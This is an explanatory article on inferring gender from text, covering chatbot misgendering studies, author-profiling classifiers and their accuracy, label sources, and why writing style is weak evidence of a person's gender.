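# Gender inference from text and the harms of misgendering users

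## What it means to infer a person's gender

Gender inference means assigning a gender to a person from indirect evidence, such as their writing, name, face or past choices. Researchers do it on purpose, for instance to estimate how many authors in a library catalog are women when the catalog lists only names. Chatbots and other language systems do it in passing as they generate text, and they may act on the guess when they address a user, answer a question or recommend something. If the guess is wrong, the system misgenders the person by addressing, describing or classifying them as a gender that is not theirs.

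In *ProText*, Kotek, Sonnenberg and colleagues (2026) had two chat models rewrite 640 short English texts. In one text, the writer is about to marry Kelsey and can't wait to call her "my wife". The text doesn't indicate the writer's own gender. Asked for a funnier version, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash had the narrator say that Kelsey had agreed "to make an honest man out of me". The model apparently inferred from "wife" that the writer was a man, though a woman or a non-binary person could also have written the original.

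Kotek and colleagues use a separate term, "gendering", for assuming a gender that the text does not indicate. The rewrite did that. Whether it also misgendered the writer depends on the writer's gender, which the text doesn't indicate. A neutral rewrite was possible. OpenAI's GPT-4o turned a very similar announcement, about a bride named Joselyn, into a news item on a "local resident" and "their engagement". That request was for a journalistic style, however, so the two outputs don't show which model is better. Both models date from 2025 or earlier, and errors of this and several related kinds appeared in only 2.2% of the data.

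### Four things that go by the name of gender

To call a guess wrong, one has to know what it was a guess about, and there are at least four candidates.

Inferring a person's gender can mean inferring the sex recorded at birth. The National Academies' *Measuring Sex, Gender Identity, and Sexual Orientation* (2022) defines sex as a cluster of bodily traits, including chromosomes, hormones and genitalia. In practice, a medical professional looks at a newborn's external genitalia and records "female" or "male".

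Gender identity is the gender a person understands themselves to be. It differs from the sex recorded at birth for transgender people and matches it for cisgender people. A non-binary person is neither exclusively a man nor exclusively a woman. The National Academies count many non-binary people as transgender, and cite estimates that a third or more of people with transgender experience have a non-binary identity.

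Perceived gender is the gender that observers attribute to a person, and observers can disagree. Nguyen, Trieschnigg and colleagues (2014), in *Why Gender and Age Prediction from Tweets is Hard*, ran an online game in which players guessed the sex of Dutch Twitter users from their tweets alone. One user had posted tweets such as "lalaloveya" with a heart, and 77% of 181 players guessed that the user was female. The researchers had recorded the user as a 16-year-old male, who mostly talked with female friends and may have picked up their style.

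Grammatical gender is a property of words. *The Gender-GAP Pipeline* (2023) gives the example of the Italian for "the book", *il libro*, which is masculine even though books have no gender. Some languages also require speakers to use gendered forms for themselves. *The Limits of BPE Tokenization in Polish* (2026) points out that in the Polish first-person past tense, a woman says *zrobiłam* ("I did") and a man says *zrobiłem*. A model that drafts a Polish message for a user has to pick one of these forms. English requires far fewer gendered forms, but readers still infer gender where it isn't stated. Cao and Daumé (2019), in *Toward Gender-Inclusive Coreference Resolution*, give the sentence "My cousin is a librarian", from which many people infer that the cousin is a woman, although none of the words is feminine.

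It is often hard to tell which of these the labels in a dataset record. Of 107 speech-technology papers that *Beyond the binary* (2024) reviews, 73.8% never define gender, 80.4% do not distinguish it from sex, and 86% treat it as having two values. Cao and Daumé could not work out which notion was used in GAP, a test set for matching pronouns to names. *A Survey on Gender Bias in Natural Language Processing* (2021) notes that researchers frequently have to determine gender from the data because nobody supplied it.

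In the Twitter game, outside annotators went through each user's tweets, profile, and Facebook and LinkedIn pages, and the researchers called the result "biological sex". But the annotators saw no birth certificates, so what they recorded looks more like perceived gender, based on more information than the players had. Some studies do ask people directly. *Name-based demographic inference and the unequal distribution of misrecognition* compares the output of name-based tools with what journal authors reported about themselves in a survey. When the labels come from observers, though, a high score means that a program's output matches the observers' judgments. A program that misgenders a transgender woman is therefore scored as correct if the annotators also took her for a man.

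### Writer, addressee, person described

A system can misjudge the gender of the person who wrote a text, the person it addresses, or a third person it describes. Dinan, Fan and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-Dimensional Gender Bias Classification*, call these three cases "speaking as", "speaking to" and "speaking about". Given "Hey, John, I'm Jane!", their classifier should mark the writer as feminine and the addressee as masculine.

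In a conversation with a chatbot, the user is usually the writer of the question and the addressee of the reply. When the system drafts or rewrites something in the user's name, as with the Kelsey text, it writes as the user. But someone may paste in a landlord's letter or want help with a note to a colleague, and a system that misses these exceptions will attribute the landlord's gender to the tenant.

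Some languages mark the gender of both the speaker and the person addressed. In *User-Centric Gender Rewriting*, Alhafni, Habash and Bouamor (2022) built a system for Arabic sentences in which "I" and "you" are two different users, each with their own preferred grammatical gender. English "I" and "you" don't mark gender, so a wrong guess about an English-speaking user appears in other words, such as a noun like "man", a "sir", or a retelling in the third person.

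In *Agree to Disagree?*, Subramonian, Gautam and colleagues (2025) examined three existing test sets for misgendering by language models. All three introduce a third person, such as an accountant or somebody named Aamari, with a pronoun and check whether the model keeps using it. Such a test would not catch a phrase like "an honest man". The researchers also had people read 2,400 model outputs and found that misgendering went well beyond pronouns, including gendered words that the model had added needlessly.

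### Four kinds of evidence

Suppose a user opens a chat with "As a mother of two, I need a bedtime routine that works." An explicit statement like this is the best evidence of a user's gender that a system can get from text, but it can still mislead if the user is writing dialogue for a character or drafting a post for someone else. The statement must also be about the user. "My wife hates camping" states the wife's gender but leaves the writer's open.

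A name is weaker evidence. Most English readers would take Margaret to be a woman's name, but Robin gives little indication of gender. Models can do well when names divide clearly by gender. In *Gendered Cultural Discourse in Japan across the Prewar-Postwar Transition* (2025), GPT-4o mini classified Japanese names by gender with an average accuracy of 93.7% across four datasets. But each test used 50 male and 50 female names, which left no room for non-binary people, and the tests used lists of names rather than actual people. *Stop! In the Name of Flaws* (Gautam, Subramonian et al., 2024) surveys the problems with inferring traits from names, including systematic error and cultural insensitivity.

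A model may infer gender from the topic a person writes about. "How do I get mud off my hunting boots?" suggests that the user hunts, but doesn't state their gender. In the *ProText* tests, GPT-4o read a first-person complaint about straying onto park land while hunting and reported that a local hunter had "found himself" in a confrontation. Models readily guess gender from topic when asked. Bolzoni and Capraro (2026), in *Gender bias across LLMs is common and highly heterogeneous*, showed ten recent models sentences in a child's spelling, about things like a doll or a Superman figure, and asked for the writer's name, age and gender. Alibaba's Qwen3.6 answered that the writer was a boy every time it saw a stereotypically masculine sentence. Other models departed from the stereotype more often, and Mistral Small 4 did so the most on those sentences. Because the prompt required a gender, the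 experiment shows which way models lean but not how often they would guess without being asked.

Style is how a person writes, whatever the subject. For example, the same request could be written as "Fix this paragraph." or "Could we maybe fix this paragraph together?" *It's How You Ask* (2026) uses a similar pair of prompts because linguists have found that women use collective pronouns like "we" more often than men do. This is only a difference in frequency, since plenty of men write the second sentence, and a woman who writes it may write the first when she's in a hurry.

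Topic and style are also hard to separate. *Authorship identification under domain shift* (2023) describes a study of two Greek journalists who both covered culture and politics. Measures meant to capture style, such as vocabulary richness and the frequency of small words like "and", shifted with the topic. Which of the two wrote longer sentences even depended on the topic. When a program used only 22 topic-neutral measures, it identified the topic 49% of the time, about chance, but still picked the right journalist 93% of the time. So style can be evidence separate from topic, at least for telling apart two known writers with a body of work each. Inferring a stranger's gender from one message is much harder.

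### Counting right and wrong guesses

Take an imaginary classifier that reads messages from 100 users. It can answer "male" or "female", or decline to answer.

| Users | Labeled "male" | Labeled "female" | No label | Wrongly labeled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 men | 48 | 3 | 9 | 3 of 60 (5%) |
| 35 women | 7 | 18 | 10 | 7 of 35 (20%) |
| 5 non-binary people | 2 | 2 | 1 | 4 of 5 (80%) |
| All 100 | 57 | 23 | 20 | 14 of 100 (14%) |

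Declining to label a user is called abstention, and coverage is the share of users who get a label, here 80%. Accuracy is the share of those labels that are right, here 66 of 80, or 82.5%. The majority baseline is the accuracy of always giving the most common label. Answering "male" for everyone would be right for 60 of the 100 users, and for 51 of the 80 whom the classifier labeled (64%). The classifier beats this baseline, but a good part of its accuracy could be achieved just by guessing that every user is male.

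The last column shows the subgroup error rate, the share of people in one group whom the classifier labels wrongly. The rate for women is four times the rate for men. Neither label is right for the five non-binary users, so a classifier can avoid an error on them only by abstaining, and a binary classifier, which must always give one of the two labels, would get all five wrong. Yet these users have little effect on overall accuracy. Leaving them out of the data, as many datasets in effect do, raises it to 87%.

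Abstention also has a drawback. If this classifier had to label the remaining 20 users and got only half of them right, its accuracy would fall to about 75%. An accuracy figure is therefore hard to interpret without the coverage, the share of users the classifier labeled.

*Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (2026) reports testing an automatic labeler on 9,600 model-written narratives whose main character had a stated gender. The labeler matched that gender in 90.5% of cases, answered "none" in 4.0% and gave the other gender in 5.5%. If "none" counts as abstention, coverage was 96%, and accuracy on the cases it labeled was about 94%. The labeler's instructions pointed it to names, titles and pronouns, so this was close to the easiest version of the task.

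*Identifying and Mitigating Gender Cues in Academic Recommendation Letters* (2026) describes a harder version of the task. Researchers replaced the names and gendered pronouns in letters for medical residency applicants with female equivalents, so those markers no longer distinguished applicants by gender. Models still identified the applicant's gender correctly 63% of the time. Their macro F1, a score that gives each gender equal weight, was 57%. If 60% of the applicants had been of one gender, always guessing that gender would have been correct 60% of the time.

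Average accuracy can hide large differences between genders. One of the classifiers that Dinan and colleagues trained to guess an addressee's gender averaged 49% across the two genders, but it labelled nearly all the texts masculine, so it was right on 95% of the masculine texts and 3% of the feminine ones. The players in the Twitter game made errors more evenly. Their majority vote was right for 84% of 200 users, with 16 mistakes among 98 males and 16 among 102 females.

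### From evidence to remedy

A wrong guess about gender affects a person through a series of steps. In the Kelsey case, the system guessed from the word "wife" that the writer was a man. That guess is wrong if the writer is not a man. The system then acted on it by attributing the phrase "an honest man" to the user. The next question is whether this caused harm, which may be representational (in how a system depicts or classifies people) or allocative (in worse resources, opportunities or service). The last question is how to remedy any harm.

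Inferring a person's gender, misgendering them and harming them do not always happen together. A model may infer a user's gender without showing it in its reply. Researchers look for such hidden inferences with linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on the model's internal activations. A scholar who counts the women in an archive may mislabel an author who never learns of it. A correct guess can also do harm, for example if a woman who asks about salaries gets more timid advice because the system inferred that she is a woman.

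Remedies also apply at different links in the chain. A system can ask about gender, which replaces indirect evidence with a statement. It can decline to guess, or use neutral wording, as GPT-4o did with "local resident". It can also wait for a correction, but then the user has to notice the error, which may be a single word in a joke, before sending the joke to the wedding guests.

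## How text classifiers guess a writer's gender

Author profiling is the task of predicting traits of a writer, such as gender or age, from text. To build a program that predicts gender, researchers usually collect texts by people whose gender they know, or think they know, and turn each text into a list of numbers. A learning algorithm then adjusts weights on those numbers to separate the men's texts from the women's. The program uses these weights to compute how probable each label is for a new text and outputs the more probable one. Nearly all such programs are binary classifiers.

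### Turning a text into numbers

Classifiers represent a text as numbers, which researchers call features. In *Automatically Categorizing Written Texts by Author Gender* (2002), Koppel, Argamon and Shimoni counted 405 function words, such as "the", "with" and "not", which turn up whatever the subject. They also counted sequences of parts of speech, such as the preposition, article and noun in "above the table". They divided each count by the length of the text so that they could compare a long book with a short article.

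Koppel and colleagues wanted features that depend little on topic. Most later researchers have dropped that restriction and count whatever improves accuracy, including phrases such as "my wife". Many also count short runs of characters, which pick up spellings, word endings and parts of words ("lov" occurs in "love", "lovely" and "loving"). *Overview of the 2nd Author Profiling Task at PAN 2014* (Rangel, Rosso and colleagues, 2014) describes a contest in which some teams counted emoticons, punctuation marks and stretched words like "hellooooo".

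*Gender Identification in Twitter using N-grams and LSA* (2018), by a University of Ottawa team, describes a full method. The team joined 100 tweets by each person into one lower-case string. They shortened any run of a repeated letter to three, so that "sooooooo" became "sooo", and replaced links and usernames with placeholders. Then they counted every sequence of one to three words and of three to five characters, leaving out those that only one person used and those that everybody used. A sequence got a high value if it was frequent in one person's tweets but rare in other people's. For English, the team then compressed these values into 300 numbers per person, which raised accuracy by about one percentage point.

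Extra features tend to add little to such counts. The Ottawa team suspected that men swear more, and tried a dictionary of 2,648 offensive expressions. Used alone, the expressions gave an accuracy of about 66%, compared with 50% for guessing. But adding them to the word and character sequences didn't help, probably because the sequences already contained the swearing. Similarly, Basile, Dwyer and colleagues (2017) found in *N-GrAM* that part-of-speech tags, place names and additional datasets all made their program worse.

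### From numbers to a probability

Logistic regression is one of the simplest ways to get from features to a probability. It has two steps:

z = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here p is the probability that the writer's label is "female", and x₁ to xₙ are the text's n features, such as how often "the" occurs. Each feature has a weight, w₁ to wₙ, which is positive if the feature points to "female" and negative if it points to "male". The constant b is the score of a text whose features are all zero, and e is 2.718… The second line converts the score z, which can be any number, into a probability between 0 and 1. A score of 0 gives 50%, a score of 2 gives 88% and a score of −2 gives 12%.

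To fit the weights, the algorithm computes p for the training texts, compares the results with the recorded labels, and adjusts b and the weights to make those labels more probable. It repeats this until further adjustments stop helping. The Ottawa team used a related method, the linear support vector machine, which also adds up weighted features but chooses the weights that leave the widest gap between the two groups. It produces a score rather than a probability.

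An example with invented rates shows what the probability means. Suppose 1,000 women and 1,000 men each send one message, and 30% of the women's messages contain a heart emoticon, against 10% of the men's. Before the message is read, the odds that a woman wrote it are 1 to 1. A heart is three times as common in the women's messages, so finding one raises the odds to 3 to 1, a probability of 75%. The formula gives the same answer. If x is 1 for a message with a heart and 0 for one without, the best-fitting values are b = −0.25 and w = 1.35, so a message with a heart has z = 1.10 and p = 75%.

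The 75% is the share of women among the 400 people who sent a heart (300 women and 100 men), not a measure of how female any one sender is. If the program labels all 400 "female", it mislabels the 100 men, and there is no way to identify them from the heart alone.

Men wrote 900 of the 1,600 messages without a heart, so the program labels all of these "male" and is right 56% of the time. Its accuracy over all 2,000 messages is 60%. A cue can be informative where it occurs but improve overall accuracy only slightly if most messages don't contain it.

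The starting odds also matter. On a forum where 80% of the members are men, the odds that a writer is a woman start at 1 to 4. A heart raises them only to 3 to 4, a 43% chance, so "male" is still the better guess. Researchers often train their programs on equal numbers of men and women, which builds starting odds of 1 to 1 into b. On this forum, a program trained that way would label the heart-senders "female" and be wrong about most of them.

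Real programs combine thousands of cues. Adding weights in the formula amounts to multiplying odds, so if the message with the heart also contains a word that is half as common among women as among men, odds of 3 to 1 fall to 3 to 2, or 60%. This is correct only if the two cues are independent within each gender. Hearts and the word "love" often appear together, so giving both full weight would count much of the same evidence twice. Logistic regression reduces the problem by fitting all the weights together. Naive Bayes, an older method, treats every cue as independent. In tests by Koppel and colleagues, it classified only 64.4% of the fiction correctly, while their own method reached 79.5%. The gap was much smaller on 3,232 blog posts, for which *Blog Data Showdown* (Sinshaw, He and colleagues, 2025) reports 76.2% for naive Bayes and 76.6% for a support vector machine with the same selection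 of features.

### From books to tweets

The 2002 study used 566 documents from the British National Corpus, a large collection of British English. Most were book-length, the average was about 34,000 words, and each genre had equal numbers by women and men. Accuracy was 77.3% overall. It rose to 79.5% for fiction and 82.6% for nonfiction when the researchers trained a separate classifier for each, the source of the often-quoted figure of "about 80%". *Gender, genre, and writing style in formal written texts* (Argamon, Koppel and colleagues, 2003) reported that men and women differed significantly in their use of pronouns in both fiction and nonfiction.

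Some of the differences were large by the standards of such research. In fiction, men used "the" 520 times per 10,000 words and women 418 times. Women used "she" about twice as often as men. With just 16 features, the program classified 76.8% of the fiction correctly. But the word rates come from whole books. In a 30-word message, men would use "the" 1.6 times on average and women 1.3 times, so a single message would hardly ever show the difference.

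Researchers then turned to blogs, which were plentiful and often came with a profile that stated the blogger's gender. Rangel and colleagues summarize a study of 71,000 blogs that added topical words to the stylistic features and again reached about 80% accuracy. Men blogged more about politics, technology and money, and women more about their personal lives, according to the Ottawa paper. Another study summarized by Rangel and colleagues used blog segments of only 15 words and reached 72.1% accuracy.

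Since 2013, much of the research has centered on PAN, a series of contests on analyzing texts and their authorship. In a PAN contest, or "shared task", every team gets the same training data and submits a program, which the organizers run on texts the team hasn't seen. The early author profiling tasks covered social media, blogs, tweets and hotel reviews. In 2016, teams trained their programs on tweets and the organizers tested them on other kinds of text, where scores dropped sharply.

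*Overview of the 6th Author Profiling Task at PAN 2018* (Rangel, Rosso and colleagues, 2018) describes a task in which 23 teams predicted only gender. The data contained 100 tweets per author and equal numbers of men and women, so always guessing the same gender would be right 50% of the time. The Ottawa program was the most accurate on English text, at 82.2%. The average across teams was 76.9%, and a simple baseline that counted the 5,000 most common words reached 74.1%.

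With 100 tweets from each person, the best program still mislabeled nearly one person in five, and it beat plain word counting by about eight percentage points. The exact ranking probably means little, because the second- and third-placed programs were about a point behind, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. The Ottawa team warned against treating a score on one test set as final, since its program's accuracy varied considerably across different portions of the training data.

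### What fine-tuned transformers changed

A transformer is a neural network that represents each word in the context of the words around it. Its developers first train it on a large amount of general text. Researchers can then fine-tune it by continuing the training on a smaller set of texts with gender labels. The last step still turns a weighted sum of features into a probability, but researchers no longer have to choose which features to count. The network computes the features itself, as numbers, and fine-tuning adjusts how it computes them.

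Fine-tuned transformers saved work, but in these comparisons they were usually only slightly more accurate than logistic regression. *What Can Go Wrong in Authorship Profiling* (Chen, Roth and Falenska, 2024) tested both on the same data. On blogs, logistic regression was right 76% of the time and RoBERTa, a fine-tuned transformer, 79%. On English conversations from the 2013 PAN task, the figures were 60% and 64%. In *Gender Identification in Brazilian Portuguese Product Reviews* (Melo and Figueiredo, 2026), a fine-tuned transformer beat both logistic regression and a prompted chat model, GPT-4o, by less than one point. In *Generalization in Author Profiling*, by Meier, Boland and colleagues, logistic regression was the most accurate method tested on the 2017 PAN data.

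Transformers also need a fair amount of text from each person. In *Gender prediction using limited Twitter Data*, Burghoorn, de Boer and Raaijmakers (2020) fine-tuned a Dutch model on tweets from 720 users. Its F1 score, which penalizes both missed cases and false alarms, was 0.83 with 200 tweets per person and 0.72 with 20. Older methods had already reached about 0.83 on the Dutch part of the same collection.

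The best evidence for transformers comes from Italian. In *DADIT*, Lupo, Bose and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a multilingual model on the profile descriptions and tweets of about 17,000 users, with their names hidden. It labeled 88.1% of the test users correctly, and a larger version reached 90.9%, while always guessing the majority gender would have scored 64.4%. *DADIT* didn't test a word-counting classifier, so it's unclear how much the transformer contributed. Italian also makes the task easier, since its writers often have to mark their own gender. A woman who is tired writes *sono stanca*, and a man writes *sono stanco*. Word counts can't carry over to another language at all, but the smaller model, fine-tuned only on Italian, labeled 82.0% of German users correctly, though the majority baseline there was 78.9%.

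### Where the labels come from

The labels in these studies also contain errors. Lupo and colleagues labeled 1.3 million of 2.1 million Twitter users by comparing their profile names with a list of common Italian names and their usual gender. Three members of the team checked a sample and judged more than 99% of the labels correct. But a transgender man who still uses his old name online would get the wrong label, and a checker who saw only his profile might agree with it. The list has no label for non-binary people, and the method leaves out everyone whose profile name isn't on the list.

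To label the 2014 PAN blogs and tweets, two annotators looked up each author on LinkedIn and judged gender from the photograph and name, and a third decided if they disagreed. These labels therefore record perceived gender. The organizers also discarded authors whose gender seemed unclear, which probably made the data cleaner but removed some of the people a classifier is most likely to misgender. The labels for the 2018 task, including those used to calculate the winning score of 82.2%, also came from names, photographs and profile descriptions.

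Self-description comes closest to gender identity, provided that the site offers the right option and the user answers truthfully. The 2013 PAN data included authors who were pretending to be minors, whom Chen and colleagues had to remove, and there is little reason to trust these people's stated gender more than their stated age. Researchers may also discard answers that don't fit their design. *A Computational Framework for Interpretable Text-Based Personality Assessment from Social Media* (2025) describes labels from Reddit "flairs", short tags that users attach to their names. The researchers searched for tags containing "/f/" or "/m/" and kept only users who stated a binary gender, while acknowledging that gender isn't binary.

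Forum membership is a less direct source of gender labels. For most of the Reddit data in *Auditing Gender Analyzers on Text Data* (2023), two annotators assigned a gender based on the forum where the person had posted. A husband who asks a question in a women's health forum would count as a woman. Labels assigned this way also let a classifier score well by recognizing the forum's topic. The paper's transformer, fine-tuned and tested on Reddit data, reached 84% accuracy across three labels, including non-binary, but some of that accuracy may reflect the forums' topics rather than how their members write.

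### What people use it for

Marketing is the use researchers mention most readily. According to PAN's *Author Profiling 2018* (2018), a company might analyze blogs and product reviews to learn the demographics of the people who like or dislike its products, which requires only totals. The company could also use a person's predicted gender to decide which advertisement or recommendation to show them, in which case each mistake affects the person who was mislabeled.

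Forensic investigators may want to profile whoever wrote an anonymous threat. Burghoorn and colleagues were thinking of chat rooms, where a man may pose as a woman. Forensic use is demanding because a case usually depends on one writer, who may have left only a few short messages. An accuracy of 80% on a balanced test set gives an investigator a weak lead and would be a poor reason to rule out a suspect.

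When data doesn't include gender, social scientists infer it to compare what men and women post. Auditors can do the same to look for discrimination. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a site removes women's posts more often than men's, and the site keeps no record of gender. In this example, there are as many women as men, the classifier mislabels 20% of each, and its errors are unrelated to removals. One-fifth of the people in each labeled group are then of the other gender, so if the site removes 20% of women's posts and 10% of men's, the auditor will see 18% and 12%. The gap shrinks from ten points to six. An auditor who knows the error rates can correct the removal rates for each group, but this doesn't show which users the classifier mislabeled.

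More recently, Sotto Porat and Rabinovich (2025), in *Who are you, ChatGPT?*, ran gender classifiers on six language models' replies to open-ended questions from Reddit and compared them with replies by people. The label on a model's reply indicates only whether the reply resembles texts that the classifier's training data attributed to women or to men, and cannot be right or wrong about the author.

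## Why writing is weak evidence of gender

Women and men do write differently on average. Bamman, Eisenstein and Schnoebelen (2012), in *Gender Identity and Lexical Variation in Social Media*, studied 9.2 million tweets by 14,464 people in the United States. They found more than 500 words, emoticons and other items that were significantly more common among women, and more than 500 that were significantly more common among men. Women used emoticons and abbreviations such as "omg" about 40% more often than men, and men mentioned teams, companies, products and people by name about 30% more often than women. A logistic regression model that used counts of the 10,000 most common items assigned 88% of the users the gender usually associated with their first name. Labelling everyone male would have been correct for 56% by the same measure.

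These differences are between large groups, but a system that guesses a user's gender has to apply them to one person. The two groups overlap heavily on almost any single feature.

### Adding up small differences

An idealized model shows how much the overlap matters. Suppose that women's and men's scores on some feature, such as how often they use "she", each follow a bell curve with the same spread, and that the women's average is d standard deviations higher. (About two-thirds of a group lie within one standard deviation of its average.) If there are equal numbers of women and men, the best rule is to guess "woman" for anyone above the midpoint between the two averages and "man" for anyone below it. Each average is d/2 from the midpoint, so

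accuracy = Φ(d/2)

where Φ(x) is the share of a bell curve that lies below a point x standard deviations above its average. Psychologists conventionally call a difference of 0.2 small. It gives an accuracy of Φ(0.1), or 54%, barely better than a coin. Even a difference of 0.8, which they call large, gives only 66%.

Programs do better by combining features. If a program adds up a person's scores on k features, each with the same difference d, the gap between the two group averages is kd. If the features are independent within each gender, the sum has a standard deviation of √k, so the gap in standard deviations is D = kd/√k = d√k. A hundred features with d = 0.2 give D = 2 and an accuracy of Φ(1), or 84%.

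Real features are not independent. Someone who writes "omg" probably also writes "lol", whatever their gender. Suppose that every pair of features has the same small correlation ρ within each gender. The variance of the sum, which is the square of its standard deviation, then rises from k to k + k(k−1)ρ, and

D² = (kd)² / (k + k(k−1)ρ) = kd² / (1 + (k−1)ρ)

As k grows, D² approaches d²/ρ. With d = 0.2 and a correlation ρ of only 0.02, the limit is 2, so accuracy cannot exceed Φ(√2/2), or about 76%.

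| Number of features (d = 0.2) | Accuracy if independent | Accuracy if each pair correlates at 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54.0% | 54.0% |
| 10 | 62.4% | 61.5% |
| 100 | 84.1% | 71.9% |
| 1,000 | 99.9% | 75.5% |
| No limit | 100% | 76.0% |

The 76% does not predict accuracy on real text, because some words separate the genders much better than others, and a program can use this unevenness to cancel out part of what the features share. Bamman and colleagues reached 88%. The model still helps explain why new features often add little to a program that already has thousands, as the Ottawa team found with its dictionary of swear words.

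### The TweetGenie game

Nguyen and colleagues ran a guessing game on their TweetGenie website that shows how much people can infer from a small amount of text. The researchers chose 200 Dutch Twitter users at random from a labeled collection. Players saw 20 to 40 tweets by each user, with names, usernames and links replaced, and guessed the user's sex and age. After discarding sessions with implausible answers, the researchers had 41,989 guesses, or about 210 per user.

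Players who made at least seven guesses were right about sex 71% of the time on average. A logistic regression program that counted words was right 69% of the time. The majority vote of all the players was right for 84% of the users, because pooling the guesses cancels out many individual mistakes.

Pooling guesses can't fix a mistake that most players make. The majority was wrong about 32 users, and the program was also wrong about 21 of them, or 10.5% of the 200. Random guessing would have done better than the program on those 32. For example, 77% of players took the 16-year-old boy for a girl. His tweets were full of hearts, which girls use more often, so the evidence was misleading, and more players would only have made the wrong answer look more certain.

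Other users gave little evidence in either direction. A 40-year-old woman tweeted that she had fallen flat on her face and so had the Dutch cabinet, and 46% of players guessed that she was female. For a 15-year-old girl who greeted her "cutiesss", 96% did. The percentages for all the users were spread along the whole range, with considerable overlap between men and women, rather than clustered at the two ends as they would be if tweets sorted people neatly into two groups.

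Nguyen and colleagues took the crowd's score as a sign of how hard the task is, but noted that it need not be an upper bound. Players can use only the patterns they notice or expect, while a program can combine thousands of weak ones and becomes more accurate with more text. A later Dutch experiment, reported in *Bleaching Text* (van der Goot, Ljubešić and colleagues, 2018), supports this. People and a word-based program guessed the gender of 200 users from the same 20 tweets per user. The people were right 70.5% of the time and the program 69.0%. With 200 tweets per user, the program reached 81.0%.

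### Several styles for each gender

Averages mislead partly because women don't all write the same way, and neither do men. Bamman and colleagues tested this by using a program to sort equal numbers of women and men into clusters by the words they used, without giving the program their gender. Gender mattered a good deal, since 14 of the 17 clusters with at least 100 people were at least 60% female or 60% male.

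But several of these clusters reversed the overall trends. Spellings like "lol" and "haha" made up 3.6% of women's words and 3.4% of men's across the whole dataset, but only 1.9% in the cluster with the highest share of women, 90%. That cluster's typical words included "recipe", "giveaway" and "hubs" (for husband), and the researchers suspected that its members were older. Men overall used 0.69 taboo words per hundred words and women 0.47, but the rate was only 0.34 in a cluster of people who tweeted about software development, 85% of whom were men.

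A program that gives "lol" one fixed weight will therefore misread it for some groups, though it can often make up for this with other words, such as "hubs". It has more trouble with people who write like a cluster dominated by the other gender. The mostly female clusters included 1,242 men and the mostly male ones 1,052 women, together nearly a fifth of everyone in the 17 clusters. A few of these people may have been mislabeled, since the labels came from first names, but the typical name in the data was used almost entirely by one gender.

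### Genre and topic

The clusters also suggest that men name more people and companies because more men tweeted about subjects full of names. Women in the clusters about sports, politics and technology named them at well above the average rate for men. Bamman and colleagues concluded that subject matter probably explains the difference better than a general male preference for facts.

Herring and Paolillo (2006), in *Gender and genre variation in weblogs*, had found something similar for the small grammatical words that Koppel and colleagues used to avoid the influence of topic. They collected 127 entries from 44 blogs, roughly balanced between women and men and between two genres: diaries, about the blogger's own life, and "filters", which comment on outside events. The supposedly female words were pronouns such as "I" and "we", while the supposedly male ones included "the", "a" and numbers.

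Once the researchers took genre into account, neither set of words was related to gender overall. Diaries had more of the "female" words and filters more of the "male" ones, whoever wrote them, though the link was weaker for filters. Women and men still used some individual words at different rates. Women used "we" more, as expected, but men used "you" more, the opposite of what the earlier research had implied.

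A program can appear to detect gender when it is only detecting genre. Suppose 70% of women's blog entries are diaries, but only 30% of men's are. A program that labels the authors of diaries "female" and all others "male" will be right 70% of the time on a balanced sample, without detecting any other difference between women's and men's writing. On a site that hosts only diaries, half of them by women, it will label everyone "female" and be right half the time.

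Herring and Paolillo also ran 66 of the blog entries through the Gender Genie, a popular website built on the research by Koppel, Argamon and their colleagues. The site identified the author's gender 45.5% of the time, no better than chance. When "female" was counted as diary and "male" as filter, its answers matched the entry's genre 61% of the time.

The sample was small, so it could easily have missed modest differences. Herring and Paolillo themselves expected women and men to still differ within a genre in things like politeness and assertiveness, which they didn't measure. Still, the word "the" illustrates their point well. In the fiction that Koppel and colleagues studied, men used it about a quarter more often than women. In the blogs, its use depended on genre but not significantly on gender, and in the tweets, Bamman and colleagues found no association between the word and gender.

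People often choose their own topics, which makes it hard to tell whether a difference in language comes from the writer or the topic. Herring and Paolillo describe an experiment by Janssen and Murachver that avoided this problem by assigning topics to students. The topic affected the students' language more than any other factor. The students used more language features associated with women when describing emotional situations, and more features associated with men when debating politics.

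Research on identifying individual authors has the same difficulty separating style from content. *Predicting Steering Vectors and Adapter Weights for Few-Shot Author-Style Transfer* (2026) describes a program meant to recognize authors by style. It named the right author for 53.2% of research abstracts, against 0.5% for random guessing. When the researchers had a model write style-neutral abstracts with the same content, the program still scored 31.0%, so it could reach over half of its original accuracy from content alone. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was given only the titles and abstracts of 34 recent papers and named people likely to work on each topic. For 53% of the papers, at least one of those people was a co-author.

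The full text gave higher accuracy, which suggests that style helps too. But success at identifying authors doesn't carry over to guessing gender, because one person's writing habits can be very consistent and still differ from those of most people of the same gender.

### Writing for an audience

People also adjust their writing to their readers, as the boy in the Twitter game may have done with his female friends. Herring had earlier noticed a "list effect" in academic email discussions. Participants tended to write in a more "female" style on lists with a female majority and a more "male" style on lists with a male majority, regardless of their own gender.

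Bamman and colleagues looked for this pattern in Twitter users' connections, counting two users as connected if each had mentioned the other, at least two weeks apart. On average, 58% of a woman's connections were women. The figure was 77% among the tenth of women whose language the program rated most typically female, and 40% among the tenth it rated least typically female. Similarly, men's connections were 78% male among those with the most typically male language and 49% male among those with the least.

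These correlations don't prove that people adapt to their friends. A woman who follows ice hockey may meet more men and also use more hockey words, without changing her style for anyone. In either case, a program is more likely to misjudge people who spend their time with the other gender. Chatbot users write for a different kind of audience, so only tests on real chatbot conversations can show which cues still predict gender there.

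### What readers expect

Human guessers also use stereotypes. Flekova, Carpenter and colleagues (2016), in *Analyzing Biases in Human Perception of User Age and Gender from Text*, paid people to guess the gender of 2,607 Twitter users who had stated it elsewhere online. Nine people judged each user, each seeing 20 tweets. Individual guesses were right 75.7% of the time and the majority vote 85.8%, close to the Dutch result.

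The guessers took sports, politics, business and technology as signs of a man, and shopping, housework, beauty and feelings as signs of a woman. All of these associations were in the right direction, but Flekova and colleagues argue that people relied on them too much. For example, words like "players" and "teams" had a correlation of −0.37 with how female a user seemed to the guessers, but only −0.28 with whether the user was female.

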